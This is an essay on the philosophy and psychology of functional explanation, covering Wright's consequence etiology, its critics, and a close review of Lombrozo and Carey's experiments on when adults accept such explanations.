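# Consequence etiology: experiments on when people accept functional explanations

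## What does it mean for something to exist because of what it does?

A functional explanation accounts for why a thing exists, or why it has a certain feature, by citing what the thing does. Examples are "we have hearts because they pump blood" and "telephones exist for communication." Philosophers also call these explanations teleological, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal, and have argued since Aristotle about when they are good explanations. The psychologists Lombrozo and Carey (2006) ran five experiments, reported in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, on when ordinary adults accept them. They took their hypothesis from the philosopher Larry Wright, and their experiments are hard to understand without knowing his theory and the debate around it.

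Comparing hearts and telephones with rain makes the disagreement clearer. Rain makes plants grow, just as hearts pump blood, and plants benefit from rain as the body benefits from its heart. Yet "it rains so that plants can grow" sounds wrong to most Western adults, so a useful effect is not enough to make a functional explanation acceptable. Something about how hearts and telephones came to exist must separate them from rain. For telephones, the obvious candidate is that somebody wanted to talk at a distance, but this kind of explanation doesn't work for hearts, because nobody set out to make them.

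### The order of time

Causes come before their effects. A heart has to exist before it can pump blood, so saying that it exists because it pumps blood seems to explain an earlier thing by a later one.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, resolved this puzzle for human action. On their account, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws together with conditions that held before or during the event. A future goal cannot be one of those conditions, and the person may never reach it. But a desire for the goal and a belief that this course of action is the likeliest way to achieve it do come before the action. Lombrozo and Carey give the example of Aristotle crossing a road to get to the other side. "To get to the other side" is shorthand for an intention he had before he crossed, so the explanation holds even if a cart knocks him down halfway.

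The same account works for telephones, because their makers also had intentions. Hempel and Oppenheim offered no comparable account for organs. They argued that a butterfly's colouring may hide it from birds, but nobody can infer from this effect that the butterfly has the colouring, so the effect does not explain the colouring. They took the same view of red blood corpuscles and oxygen. They granted that biologists who looked for purposes had often made real discoveries. But they suspected that purposes appeal to us partly because we know them from our own conduct, so hearing of one gives us a feeling of understanding whether or not it explains anything. On their view, "Hearts exist because they pump" is no better an explanation than the sentence about rain.

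### Wright's two conditions

Wright thought that philosophers had given up on organs too early. In an article of 1973, "Functions", and a book of 1976, *Teleological Explanations*, he argued that functional explanations are ordinary causal explanations, including the ones with no intention behind them. In Lombrozo and Carey's statement of his analysis, a function F can explain X if and only if

1. F is a consequence of X, and
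2. X is there because it results in F.

The "because" is causal. Together the conditions describe a loop in which X produces F, and the fact that X produces F helped bring X about. Rain helps plants grow, but that is not why it falls. It falls because water vapour condenses, and it falls just as readily on bare rock.

When Aristotle crosses the road to get to the other side, getting there is a consequence of crossing. The crossing also happens because it has that result. Aristotle expects walking to take him over, and he would have stayed where he was if he had expected it to land him in a ditch. Hempel and Oppenheim's prior intention is thus one way among others that a behaviour can happen because of its consequence. The case in which the cart knocks Aristotle down is a small problem, since his walking never has the consequence in question. Wright's own formula for goal-directed behaviour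 handles this case by referring to what the behaviour *tends* to bring about.

The loop for eyes runs through many generations. Seeing is a consequence of having eyes. Among the distant ancestors of today's animals, some had organs that responded to light and others had worse ones or none. Those that saw better found food and escaped predators more often, left more offspring, and passed the organs on. An animal alive today therefore has eyes partly because its ancestors' eyes let them see. Their seeing came before the eyes it helps explain, so the cause still precedes the effect.

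Lombrozo and Carey also list operant conditioning, in which an animal learns from the consequences of its behaviour, as a process that satisfies Wright's conditions without anyone intending the effect. Suppose a rat presses a lever by chance and a food pellet drops. It presses again, more pellets drop, and after some days it presses constantly. Food is a consequence of pressing, and the rat presses now because pressing has resulted in food. (Training an AI system by reward has the same outline.) The rat presses this morning because of last week's pellets, not because of the pellet this press will release. As with the eyes, the effects of earlier members of a type explain later members, so no single press or eye causes itself.

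Wright says that a thing has a *consequence etiology* when its effects helped to cause it to exist or to be as it is ("etiology" means the causes of something). A *design etiology* is a consequence etiology in which someone intended the thing to have the effect. Telephones have a design etiology. Eyes and the rat's lever-pressing have a consequence etiology that involves no design. Rain has no consequence etiology with respect to its effects on plants.

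Design fits the general definition slightly less well than it appears to. A telephone's inventor acts on a belief, formed before the first call, about what the device will do. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, pointed out that this belief is the cause, rather than the device's actual performance. The closest he could come to a case where performance is part of the cause was a designer who notices a similar device working in a similar system, concludes that a new one would work too, and builds it. Most engineers are in roughly that position, so counting an expected effect as an effect does little harm.

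### Selection for and selection of

Hearts make a thumping sound as they pump blood, so every ancestor that survived because its heart pumped also had a heart that thumped. Why, then, does only the pumping explain why hearts exist?

The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the standard answer in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using the example of a child's toy. The toy is a closed cylinder with several shelves inside, each with smaller holes than the one above. It contains balls of different sizes. Balls of the same size share a colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom. Sober wrote that there has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small ones. The green balls get through the holes because they are small, and they would still reach the bottom if they were painted red.

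A process selects *for* the property whose effects determine what gets selected, and there is selection *of* whatever accompanies that property. Natural selection selected for hearts that pump, and this was also selection of hearts that thump. Mitchell (1987) made selection part of her analysis in her dissertation, *"Why" Functions*. On her analysis, an effect can be causally relevant to a thing's presence if some process picked the thing from a range of alternatives for having that effect.

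A heart's beating moves blood, and the moving blood feeds cells and carries off waste. Removing any link in this chain would remove the advantage, so there was selection for every link. Theories in Wright's line exclude the heart's thumping sound as a function, but they give no reason to call one link in the chain *the* function. Zuber (2025), in *Forward-Looking Concept Functions and the Function/Accident Distinction*, counts this among the well-known problems with such theories.

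### Boorse's counterexamples

Christopher Boorse attacked Wright's account more directly, describing loops that meet both of Wright's conditions but in which nobody would see a function. In the best known, from *Wright on Functions* (Boorse, 1976), a hose full of chlorine springs a leak in a laboratory. A scientist notices, but breathes in the gas and passes out before he can mend it. The release of gas is a consequence of the leak, and the leak is still there because the gas knocked out the one person who would have mended it. By Wright's conditions, the function of the leak is to release gas. Boorse also imagined a man whose obesity keeps him from exercising, which keeps him obese, and a hornet in a woodshed whose buzzing frightens off the farmer who wants to kill it.

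Such loops are not hard to find. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, adapted one from Boorse in which a small rock in a stream holds up a larger rock. The stream would wash the small rock away without the weight on top, so the small rock stays where it is because of what it does. Rain in a large forest comes close to being another example. Trees return water to the air, and some of it falls on the forest again, so some of the rain there falls because earlier rain made trees grow. Few people would conclude that the rain is for growing trees.

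The usual solution is to require a history of selection as well as a loop. In such a history, things of a kind produced more things of that kind, and some variants did better than others because of an effect they had. The leak, the rock and the hornet lack this history. Millikan includes the requirement in her definition in *In Defense of Proper Functions*. In the basic case, a thing has a function only if it is a reproduction (a copy, in a sense she defines) of earlier things that performed that function, and only if it exists, as a matter of causal history, because they performed it. The leak and the small rock don't meet this condition, since the leak was not copied from earlier leaks that spread by gassing scientists, and the rock was not copied from anything. Karen Neander reached a similar position for biology, where she holds that a trait's function is the effect for which natural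 selection favoured it.

A drawback of this repair is that, as Zuber notes, a trait that has just arisen by mutation has no history of selection, so on these theories it has no function, however much it helps its owner. That is less odd if the aim is to explain why the trait is there, because the benefit did not produce the mutation. New inventions would have the same problem, but Millikan allows a thing to derive a function from whatever produced it, such as a maker with a purpose. A prototype that never works can therefore still have a function.

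### Cummins's alternative

Cummins rejected an assumption shared by the accounts discussed so far, that we name a thing's function to explain why the thing is there. In his view, a function explains what some larger system can do. The heart's pumping, for example, explains how the body circulates blood, but not where hearts come from.

An assembly line illustrates his positive account. The line can produce a radio because each worker or machine can do some simpler job and the jobs happen in the right order. A worker may also whistle, but his function on the line is only the contribution that helps explain how the line produces radios. The general definition does not refer to history. A part x has the function of doing φ in a system s, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to do ψ, if and only if x can do φ in s, and A adequately explains the system's capacity to do ψ partly by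 appeal to x's capacity to do φ. For example, x could be the heart, φ pumping, s the circulatory system, and ψ transporting food, oxygen and wastes.

Cummins's account has several strengths. Physiologists work out what an organ does by taking the body apart, and they can do so without knowing how the organ evolved. The account also deals well with functional equivalents, which are different things that do the same job. An artificial pump could also circulate blood, so the need for circulation cannot by itself explain why the chest contains a heart rather than some other pump. Cummins also observed that if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, we would still say that their wings are for flying.

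Cummins accepted functional explanations of why a thing is there for artifacts, where the function supplies the maker's reason. To show how much these explanations depend on the maker, he described a sundial that is not an artifact. Long ago a building collapsed, and a fragment of stone happened to lodge upright in a mosaic of the zodiac. For centuries the local people have told the time by its shadow. Cummins thought that telling the time may well be the stone's function by now, but that the stone is not there because it casts a shadow. The same is true of a hollow in a boulder that was carved by a glacier and now holds holy water.

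Cummins's boldest claim was that natural selection cannot explain why an animal has its organs in the way that a maker explains why an artifact has its parts. An animal has the organs that its inherited genetic plan specifies. Mutations change the plan whether or not the change is useful, and selection then eliminates some plans but does not create any. Sober, who did not share Cummins's view of functions, offered a comparison that helps clarify this. If a school admits only children who can read, its admissions policy explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but not why any particular child can.

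McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, replied that Cummins had confused a structure's first appearance with its continued presence. The pumping of earlier hearts helped determine which plans were still around to inherit, even though selection does not explain why a mutation occurred and no heart's pumping helped produce that same heart. Selection can also shape structures as well as eliminate them. McClamrock suggested that the first wings probably served to regulate temperature, and that once they began to help in moving about, selection for movement shaped their size and musculature. He added that the pigeons show only that *present* usefulness does not fix a function, so past usefulness still may.

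McClamrock seems to have the stronger argument about natural selection, at least on why a species has an organ of a certain form. He is less convincing about the holy-water hollow. He says the rock has its place in the ritual because it can hold water. That is true, but Cummins asked how the hollow came to be in the rock. The exchange shows that a functional explanation always explains a particular fact about a thing, and that other facts about the same thing may have nothing to do with its function.

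Cummins's account also has a weakness, because it finds functions almost everywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of a bit of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. Cummins could reply that talk of functions is a matter of degree, and is of little use when the parts do nothing simpler than the whole and their organisation explains almost nothing. This makes the silly cases less of a problem but doesn't exclude them. Godfrey-Smith concluded that both theories are partly right, because biologists sometimes ask why a trait is there and sometimes how a system works, and they use the word "function" in answering both questions.

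### What functions are, and what people accept

Röhl and Jansen (2014), in *Why functions are not special dispositions*, collect several demands that philosophers place on theories like these. A theory should separate functions from accidental effects, cover new devices, and allow for malfunction, in which a thing fails to perform a function it has. On some lists, it should also tie functions to what a thing does now rather than to a past that no longer has any influence, which is hard to reconcile with allowing for malfunction. A theory could meet all these demands and still poorly predict which explanations people find acceptable.

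William Harvey's case shows that what a function is can differ from what people mean when they attribute one. Harvey announced the function of the heart in 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin, so he cannot have *meant* that natural selection favoured hearts for circulating blood. Boorse and others raised this as an objection to theories like Wright's. Millikan replies that her definition is theoretical, like the statement that water is H₂O, and isn't meant to describe what people have in mind. People talked about water long before they knew any chemistry. Neander answered that she was analysing the term as biologists use it today. These replies defend a theory of what functions are, but they would not defend a theory of what Harvey was thinking.

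Lombrozo and Carey want to describe how people explain things, and they leave the dispute about functions to the philosophers. They turn Wright's analysis into the hypothesis that people accept a functional explanation when they believe that the effect helped to bring the thing about. They found that people's judgments partly fit this hypothesis. They set Cummins aside because people evidently do explain the existence of things by their functions, and an account that calls this practice illegitimate can't be a description of it. This is a fair reason to test Wright's analysis, but it doesn't count against Cummins's own claim that such explanations of natural things are mistakes, since many people can make the same mistake.

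Unlike Wright's original, this hypothesis takes people's beliefs into account. Aristotle held that a rock falls in order to reach its natural place, which was reasonable given his physics, even though rocks behaved then as they do now. A creationist and a biologist can both accept that we have eyes because eyes see, though the creationist attributes this to design and the biologist to a long history of selection.

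It also matters which sentence people are judging. Someone who knows the history of Cummins's sundial can, without contradiction, agree that the stone is for telling the time but deny that it is there because it tells the time. Wright's conditions, as Lombrozo and Carey use them, concern the second claim.

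## Do people judge by the kind of thing or by how it came about?

On Wright's analysis, a thing's history determines whether its function can explain it. Before Lombrozo and Carey, psychologists who studied functional explanation mostly looked at the kind of thing people were explaining. In a review of this work, Kelemen (1999) notes that Western adults don't think a cave exists to house bats, even though it may house them, but they do think noses exist for smelling. A natural hypothesis is that people accept functional explanations only in certain *domains*, or kinds of thing: artifacts and the parts of living things, but not non-living natural things.

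### Three views of the boundary

The anthropologist Scott Atran traced the boundary to an inborn mental module for thinking about living things. He argued that this module leads even young children to assume that an animal's features come from a hidden essence and do something for the animal. In his view, people later extend this way of thinking to artifacts by analogy. His evidence was that Americans and the Itza' Maya of Guatemala classify living things in similar ways. Lombrozo and Carey point out that this similarity supports a shared belief in essences but doesn't bear on functions.

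The psychologist Frank Keil thought that people have a general tendency to look for functions, which is not tied to any domain at birth. Living things and artifacts trigger it more easily because they have distinct parts that look useful. To test whether children apply this tendency selectively, he showed them either a plant or an emerald and offered two explanations of why it was green. One was that being green helps there to be more plants (or emeralds), and the other was that tiny parts mix together to give the colour. Second graders preferred the functional answer for plants and the physical answer for emeralds, while kindergartners had no clear preference.

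Deborah Kelemen, also a psychologist, objected to the wording. People seldom talk about "helping" a stone, so the children may have been avoiding the odd phrase rather than the functional explanation. In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, Kelemen (1999) therefore used the neutral wording "so that". She showed 48 schoolchildren and 16 undergraduates pictures of prehistoric animals and of natural objects from the animals' habitats. When asked why some rocks were pointy, participants could answer that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time or, in one version, that the points stopped animals from sitting on the rocks and smashing them.

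Children chose functional answers for the rocks and other natural objects 71% of the time in first grade, 75% in second grade and 57% in fourth grade. Adults chose them 11% of the time. Kelemen calls the children's habit "promiscuous teleology". She thinks it comes from their early understanding that people act to achieve goals, and that children become more selective as they learn how natural things form.

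Atran, Keil and Kelemen thus disagreed about children but described educated Western adults in much the same way. But the adult boundary is not perfectly sharp. In Kelemen's *The scope of teleological thinking in preschool children* (1999), 24 undergraduates judged whether various things were "made for something". They said yes for 96% of artifacts, 69% of whole living things and 33% of natural objects such as clouds. Kelemen suspected that the figure for living things was high partly because the question touched on religious beliefs, or because a "no" felt like denying that life has value.

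### Why domain and history are hard to separate

Kelemen didn't tell the adults in the study how the rocks had become pointy. They may have thought that rocks don't have functions, or that some physical process shaped the rocks and would have gone on whether or not animals sat there. Both lines of thought lead to the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer which one a person followed.

In everyday life, domain and causal history usually go together, because people make artifacts for some use, and natural selection (or God, for those who believe in divine creation) gives animals useful parts. But there are exceptions, and Lombrozo and Carey give the example of a teapot. Its handle is there because it lets people hold the pot, but a functional explanation would be absurd for an accidental scratch on its spout, even though both are features of the same artifact. Biology has similar cases,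 since some traits spread by genetic drift (chance changes in how common a gene is) rather than because they were useful.

Kelemen's results already suggested that people's judgments don't depend only on the kind of thing being explained. Her adults chose functional explanations of an animal's body parts 81% of the time when the part benefited the animal itself, but only 25% of the time when it benefited others. For example, they tended to reject the idea that a reptile had a long neck so that it could hold up friends who were tired from swimming. A neck is a biological part whichever function is proposed. One possible reason for the difference is that people can imagine how evolution would lengthen a neck for catching fish, but not for holding up friends. However, some of the functions that benefited others were also rather silly, which could explain some of the difference.

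In another experiment, Kelemen varied history directly by describing new objects that had been designed for one use but ended up with another. In one story, Ben makes a device for stretching clothes, and Jane falls on it and finds that it helps her bad back. Adults chose the later use as what the thing was "for" at most 17% of the time, even when somebody used it that way on purpose every day. Kelemen and Carey (2007) made the designer's intention central to their account of artifacts, in which the intended function determines what kind of thing an artifact is. However, these findings concern what a thing is for, which can be a separate question from why it is there, as Cummins's sundial shows.

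Lombrozo and Carey note that Keil and Kelemen both connected domains with causes, and that Kelemen suggested beliefs about causal history might explain the differences between domains. But neither had specified which histories make a functional explanation acceptable. Kelemen's later work suggested that intention might be the deciding factor, since the children who gave a natural thing a purpose also tended to say that someone had made it. Wright's analysis, however, doesn't require an intention. To separate these possibilities, experimenters had to tell people how each thing came to be as it is, which they had not done in the earlier choice experiments.

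### One cave, three histories

In their first experiment, Lombrozo and Carey gave 36 Harvard undergraduates three short stories each. The stories were about artifacts (satellite dishes, gardening tools and hats), biological parts (cats' ears, gophers' claws and dogs' noses) and non-living natural things (caves, rocks and dirt). In every story a person changed the thing's size, shape or colour, and the change had a useful effect. The researchers wrote each story with three different histories, which made 27 stories in all.

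In one set of stories, Sally owns a canyon park where tourists picnic in the caves. They prefer large caves because large caves echo.

- In the *Design* version, Sally knows about the echoes and enlarges all the caves to make them louder.
- In the *NICE* version, Sally has no idea that the echoes matter. She notices only that the larger caves are everyone's favourites, so she enlarges the rest.
- In the *Accident* version, Sally is reinforcing the caves for safety and enlarges them by mistake. The tourists are delighted, because large caves echo.

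NICE stands for "non-intentional consequence etiology". The name can mislead, because Sally intends to enlarge the caves in the NICE story but doesn't intend the echo. The tourists choose caves *for* their echoes, in Sober's sense, but Sally sees only that they choose large ones.

Suppose large caves did not echo. In the Design story, Sally would have had no reason to enlarge them. In the NICE story, the tourists would not have preferred large caves, so she would have left them alone. In the Accident story, she would have enlarged them anyway. The echo therefore helps cause the caves' size in the Design and NICE stories, so both have a consequence etiology, but only the Design story has a design etiology.

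A question followed each story, in this case "Why are Sally's caves large?", with five possible answers. The functional explanation was "Because larger caves produce audible echoes." Later researchers questioned the choice of "because" over "in order to". The intention-based explanation, "Because that's the way Sally wanted them", cited only what Sally wanted. The mechanistic explanation cited the immediate cause, that Sally had enlarged them, and the Accident version added the word "accidentally". The other two answers were fillers, which said that tourists go sightseeing and that Sally dislikes sandwiches.

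Participants circled "yes" for every answer they thought was true of the story and addressed the question, and rated each of those answers from 1 ("not at all satisfying") to 7 ("very satisfying"). Each person saw each domain, each history and each type of change once, so nobody read, for example, both the Design and the NICE version of the caves story.

### What the students accepted

Participants accepted the functional explanation much less often in the Accident stories than in the Design stories. The other answers followed different patterns. The table gives the percentage who accepted each answer.

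| Answer | Design | NICE | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional explanation | 86 | 50 | 17 |
| Intention-based explanation | 89 | 92 | 17 |
| Mechanistic explanation | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| True but irrelevant filler | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| Possibly false, irrelevant filler | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rates for the functional explanation differed significantly from one another. Even among people who accepted that explanation, the average satisfaction rating was lower for NICE stories (4.17) and Accident stories (3.83) than for Design stories (5.77). The Accident average is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but the difference between Design and NICE is more reliable.

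The students' other answers help show whether they understood the stories. Almost everyone accepted the mechanistic explanation and hardly anyone accepted the fillers. Students also accepted the intention-based explanation as readily for NICE stories as for Design stories, so a general reluctance to accept answers about NICE stories does not explain the drop from 86% to 50% for the functional explanation.

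Domain did not significantly affect how often people accepted the functional explanation or how satisfying they found it, and the effect of history did not differ significantly between domains. In the Design story about rocks, Fred breaks garden rocks into sharp pieces to keep birds from perching. Kelemen's adult participants nearly always rejected a similar explanation of pointy rocks, but in Fred's story the reader knows that someone made the rocks pointy for that reason.

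In *Teleological Explanation*, a one-page conference summary of the same experiment, Lombrozo and Carey (2003) state that they had expected people's judgments to follow Wright's analysis. If so, people should have accepted functional explanations about as often for the NICE stories as for the Design stories. If people required an intention to produce the effect, they should have accepted them about as rarely for the NICE stories as for the Accident stories. The actual rate of 50% fell between the two, and it took four more experiments to explain it.

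The Accident stories fit the prediction better, but not perfectly. Lombrozo and Carey write in their abstract that people accept functional explanations "only" when the function played a causal role, yet 6 of the 36 students accepted one when the function had played no such role. Some of them may have been careless, since just as many agreed that Sally "wanted" caves she had enlarged by mistake. Or they may have taken the question to be why the caves are *still* large. Sally has a good reason to leave popular caves alone, so the echo might explain why they stay large, though not how they became large.

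### Did Sally turn the caves into artifacts?

One objection is that the students may have accepted functional explanations because they treated all of these caves, rocks and animals as artifacts. None of them was natural by the end of its story. Sally had dug out the caves, and genetic engineers had redesigned the animals.

Lombrozo and Carey concede that the students may have seen every item as an artifact, but reply that the domain view would still fail. Hats and gardening tools are clearly artifacts, yet students rarely accepted functional explanations of them in the Accident stories. A hat that glows because Carl picked up the wrong dye is as much a hat as one he dyed to keep joggers safe. And if every item was an artifact, domain was the same throughout, so it cannot explain why acceptance ranged from 17% to 86%.

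Anyone who defends the view by limiting it to features that a maker gave an artifact on purpose accepts that history matters. This limit would exclude the scratch on the teapot and the accidental glow of the hats because of how they came about.

The objection does weaken a different conclusion, that domain doesn't matter. If the students saw the caves and cats' ears as artifacts, the experiment wasn't really comparing three domains, so we would expect domain to have no effect. The experiment shows that being an artifact is not sufficient for a functional explanation, but it leaves open whether people would accept such an explanation for a non-living thing that nobody had touched. Testing this would take a story in which an effect helps to bring about a natural feature without any person being involved. Godfrey-Smith's example of a small rock that stays put in a stream because it holds up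 a larger one would be a start.

### How strong is the evidence?

Thirty-six people is a small sample, though the effect of history is large. Lombrozo and Carey give no confidence intervals for the acceptance rates. Since each person read exactly one story with each history, each rate rests on 36 answers from 36 different people, and Wilson's standard formula gives these 95% intervals:

- Design: 71% to 94%
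- NICE: 34% to 66%
- Accident: 8% to 32%

The intervals don't overlap, but they are wide. An estimated half of people accept the explanation in NICE stories, though the true share could easily be a third or two thirds.

Lombrozo and Carey's statistical analysis has a flaw: it treated the 108 answers as if they came from 108 people, when they came from 36 people who gave three answers each. Someone who readily says "yes" to one story may do the same with the next. The test they used was an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. They repeated the analysis with a log-linear method, which suits yes-or-no answers better, and got the same pattern. But changing the method does not by itself account for each person having given several answers.

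The main result holds despite the flaw. The rates correspond to 31 acceptances for Design stories, 18 for NICE and 6 for Accident, so at least 25 of the 36 students must have accepted the explanation in their Design story and rejected it in their Accident story, and at most five can have done the opposite. NICE stories differ less from each of the other two kinds, but a test that compares each student's own answers still gives p-values below 0.03 for both differences, even on the least favourable assumption about which students gave which answers. The ordering of the three histories therefore seems to hold for these students and stories.

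The finding that domain had no effect is much less secure. Each combination of domain and history, such as NICE stories about artifacts, received only 12 answers. If 6 of the 12 people accepted the explanation, the 95% interval would run from about 25% to 75%. Even with the histories pooled, there were only 36 answers per domain. The test statistic for domain was 1.5 (p = 0.24), against 24.5 for history. Given a statistic of 1.5, the domains with the highest and lowest acceptance in this sample probably differed by about 15 to 20 percentage points. Even if that difference is real, the sample is too small to distinguish it from chance.

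When Kelemen's adults chose between functional and physical explanations, 81% chose the functional one for animal parts that benefited the animal, compared with 13% for natural objects with a similar kind of benefit. If that 68-point gap depended on domain alone, it would almost certainly have shown up in Lombrozo and Carey's experiment. Their results are therefore good evidence against the view that domain decides whether people accept a functional explanation regardless of history, but weak evidence that domain has no influence at all. The worry about artifacts weakens that evidence further.

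Some of the stories also fit the theory less well than the caves do. In the colour story about hats, customers prefer *brightly coloured* hats, and Carl responds by making hats that *glow in the dark*. No earlier glowing hat had caught a driver's eye, so Carl made the new hats because a somewhat different feature, bright colour, had succeeded. The stories about glowing noses and glowing dirt have the same problem, so it affects a third of the NICE stories. A student who noticed it could have rejected the functional explanation for a reason Wright would accept. The published analyses do not separate the colour stories from the others, so it is unclear whether this lowered the 50%.

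### Has anyone repeated it?

Lombrozo and Carey reused some of the stories in later experiments with students and other members of the Harvard community. When people read NICE stories without any special preparation, acceptance of the functional explanation was 53% in one experiment, 58% in another and 72% in a third. The 72% was not significantly higher than the earlier rates, but the spread is another reason not to treat 50% as a fixed number. The researchers also gave 18 people three Accident stories in a row and asked about the last one. Three people (17%) accepted the functional explanation, the same rate as in the original experiment.

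These repeats suggest that people's responses to NICE and Accident stories are fairly stable. None of the later experiments reused the Design stories, so the original laboratory did not repeat the full comparison between Design, NICE and Accident stories. The 2003 conference summary reports the same 36 participants and the same rates, so it doesn't count as a second study. No independent laboratory appears to have published a repeat of the full comparison.

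Other populations might well respond differently. Lombrozo and Carey cite work by Casler and Kelemen with Romanian Roma adults as evidence that people's willingness to accept functional explanations varies across cultures. Harvard undergraduates have also had a lot of schooling in how natural things form, which Kelemen thinks is what makes adults selective. People with less schooling might accept more functional explanations because they have different beliefs about where natural objects come from. If so, they could still respond to Sally's caves as the Harvard students did, because they would learn from the stories how the caves became large. Or they might accept the explanation even in the Accident story, which would mean they don't require the effect to have played any part in the thing's history.

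## Why did only half accept the explanation when nobody intended the effect?

Wright's analysis allows a functional explanation of the NICE stories, in which the maker doesn't know of the useful effect. Yet only half of the students accepted one, compared with 86% for the Design stories. Lombrozo and Carey considered three possible reasons. Some students may have misread the NICE stories, which are more complicated than the others, and not noticed that the effect mattered. Some may accept a functional explanation only if somebody intended the effect. Or students may want the process to fit a pattern they recognise, and most people are unfamiliar with cases like that of a park owner who enlarges caves without knowing why her visitors like them large.

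Misreading would count least against Wright's analysis, since a student who thinks that the echo made no difference to the caves should reject the explanation on that analysis. Either of the other reasons would mean that people require more than a consequence etiology to accept the explanation.

### Did people misread the stories?

One of the stories is about Fred, a genetic engineer who makes gophers that eat weeds. His clients tend to buy gophers with pointy claws, because these damage the weeds' roots as the animals dig. Fred doesn't know why, but he sees that pointy claws sell, so he gives them to all his gophers. Someone reading quickly could think Fred was just following a fashion for pointy claws, and would then reject the answer "Because the pointy claws damage weed roots."

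In their second experiment, Lombrozo and Carey gave 32 students this story and the one about Carl's glowing hats. After judging the usual five answers to each story, the students marked two more sentences as true or false. The important one was a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. For the gophers, it said that Fred probably would not have given them all pointy claws if pointy claws didn't damage weed roots. The other sentence checked that students could judge counterfactuals. Half the students judged whether the gophers would have lacked pointy claws if Fred hadn't modified them, and the rest judged a silly claim about Fred's taste for vegetables. Everyone judged the check sentence correctly.

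Students marked the important counterfactual true 81% of the time but accepted the functional explanation only 53% of the time. Each student answered both questions for two stories, which gave 64 pairs of answers. Only one set of counts for how the two answers combined is consistent with the published percentages and test statistics.

| | Counterfactual marked true | Counterfactual marked false |
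|---|---|---|
| Accepted the functional explanation | 31 | 3 |
| Rejected the functional explanation | 21 | 9 |

In 21 of the 30 rejections, the student agreed that the feature depended on its effect but still rejected the explanation. Misreading could account for the other nine. If we exclude every case in which a student marked the counterfactual false, acceptance rises only from 53% to 60%, still far below 86%.

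Acceptance of the functional explanation was 56% for the story people read first and 50% for the one they read second. This counts against the possibility that students rejected the explanation because they had missed the role of the weed roots. The counterfactual question came after the explanation, so some students might have noticed that role only when the question pointed it out. But they should then have looked for the same thing in the next story, which would have raised acceptance. Of the 32 students, 28 gave the same verdict both times. Since two fewer people accepted the explanation the second time, three of the four who changed their minds must have gone from accepting to rejecting, and one the other way.

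The 28 matching verdicts also make it unlikely that the students were guessing, since random answers would have produced only about 16 matches. Some students may have repeated their first answer just to be consistent, but even then something other than chance must have decided the first answer.

Misreading probably explains a small part of the gap. Students who accepted the explanation marked the counterfactual true 91% of the time, against 70% for those who rejected it. Lombrozo and Carey tested this difference separately for the first and second story, and it was not significant in either. They also calculated that answers to the counterfactual accounted for less than 10% of the variation in acceptance. With 32 people, a moderate relationship could easily miss significance, so the experiment does not rule one out.

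The table also gives Wright's analysis some support. Only three of the 34 acceptances of a functional explanation for Fred's gophers or Carl's hats came with the belief that the effect made no difference, which fits the low acceptance of such explanations in the Accident stories. But his analysis doesn't predict the 21 cases in the bottom left of the table.

### Does somebody have to intend the effect?

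The even split over the NICE stories could reflect two groups of people. One group would accept an explanation that cites any effect that helped to bring the feature about, as Wright does. The other would require a design etiology, so they would accept "because it damages weed roots" only if somebody wanted the roots damaged. People answered steadily in the second experiment, which is consistent with there being two groups.

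To test it, Lombrozo and Carey needed a process that has a consequence etiology without an intention but is less odd than Fred's business. They chose natural selection and compared it with artificial selection, in which a breeder picks the animals on purpose. If a large group of people insists on intention, functional explanations should be accepted much less often for natural selection. If people want a recognisable pattern, they should usually accept functional explanations for both processes, because educated adults have heard of both.

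The 36 students in this third experiment came from Harvard and other selective universities. Each student read one story from one of three pairs. One pair is about the invented purple-frocked lemur, which hunts bugs at night. In the artificial selection version, anthropologists worry that the species will die out because the lemurs are bad at catching bugs in dim light, so they breed the ones with the largest eyes. In the natural selection version, lemurs with larger and more sensitive eyes catch more bugs, live longer and have more offspring. Both stories end with lemurs that have very large eyes. The other two pairs are about a fish whose dark blue colour camouflages it and a bird that pecks at worms with its sharp beak.

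People could accept "Because large eyes are better for catching bugs" as an answer to why today's lemurs have large eyes. In the artificial selection group, 14 of 18 people (78%) accepted this kind of answer, compared with 17 of 18 (94%) in the natural selection group. Chance could easily produce this difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.34), but it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if intention were essential. The 95% interval for natural selection is 74% to 99%, well above the 50% acceptance in the original NICE stories.

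The answers about intention show that students distinguished artificial from natural selection. All 18 readers of the artificial selection stories accepted that the animals had the trait because the anthropologists (or other breeders) wanted it, and none of the 18 readers of the natural selection stories did. Nobody in either group accepted another possible answer, that the lemurs themselves wanted large eyes.

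So most of these students did not need a person to have intended the effect, but they may still have thought of natural selection as having a purpose behind it. Lombrozo and Carey raise this possibility, and also suggest that people may have heard functional explanations of animals many times. A student who has read since primary school that polar bears are white for camouflage may accept a similar sentence about a dark blue fish out of habit, without thinking about how the fish came to be blue. In that case the 94% would reflect how people have learned to talk about evolution, not what they require of an explanation.

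The worry about hidden purposes is more serious, because people with very different ideas about evolution can use the same functional wording. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, gives the example of a population of green and brown beetles that becomes entirely brown in a brown habitat. Someone who says that the beetles are brown "in order to" hide from birds may mean that birds ate the green ones, that God or Nature turned the beetles brown to protect them, or that they turned brown because they needed to. The essay reports no new data, but argues that researchers should ask what students believe about the trait's history instead of just noting that they used functional language.

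Some evidence suggests that such beliefs matter. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, cite studies which found that people who believe in Mother Nature as an agent, or in intelligent design, accept more functional explanations that science does not support. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo (2022), in *How “is” shapes “ought” for folk-biological concepts*, suggest that the common mistake of seeing natural selection as directed towards a goal may make functional explanations of animals and plants more widespread. If the students in the third experiment made this mistake, they saw a kind of design etiology in the lemur's eyes, and the intention hypothesis predicts their high acceptance.

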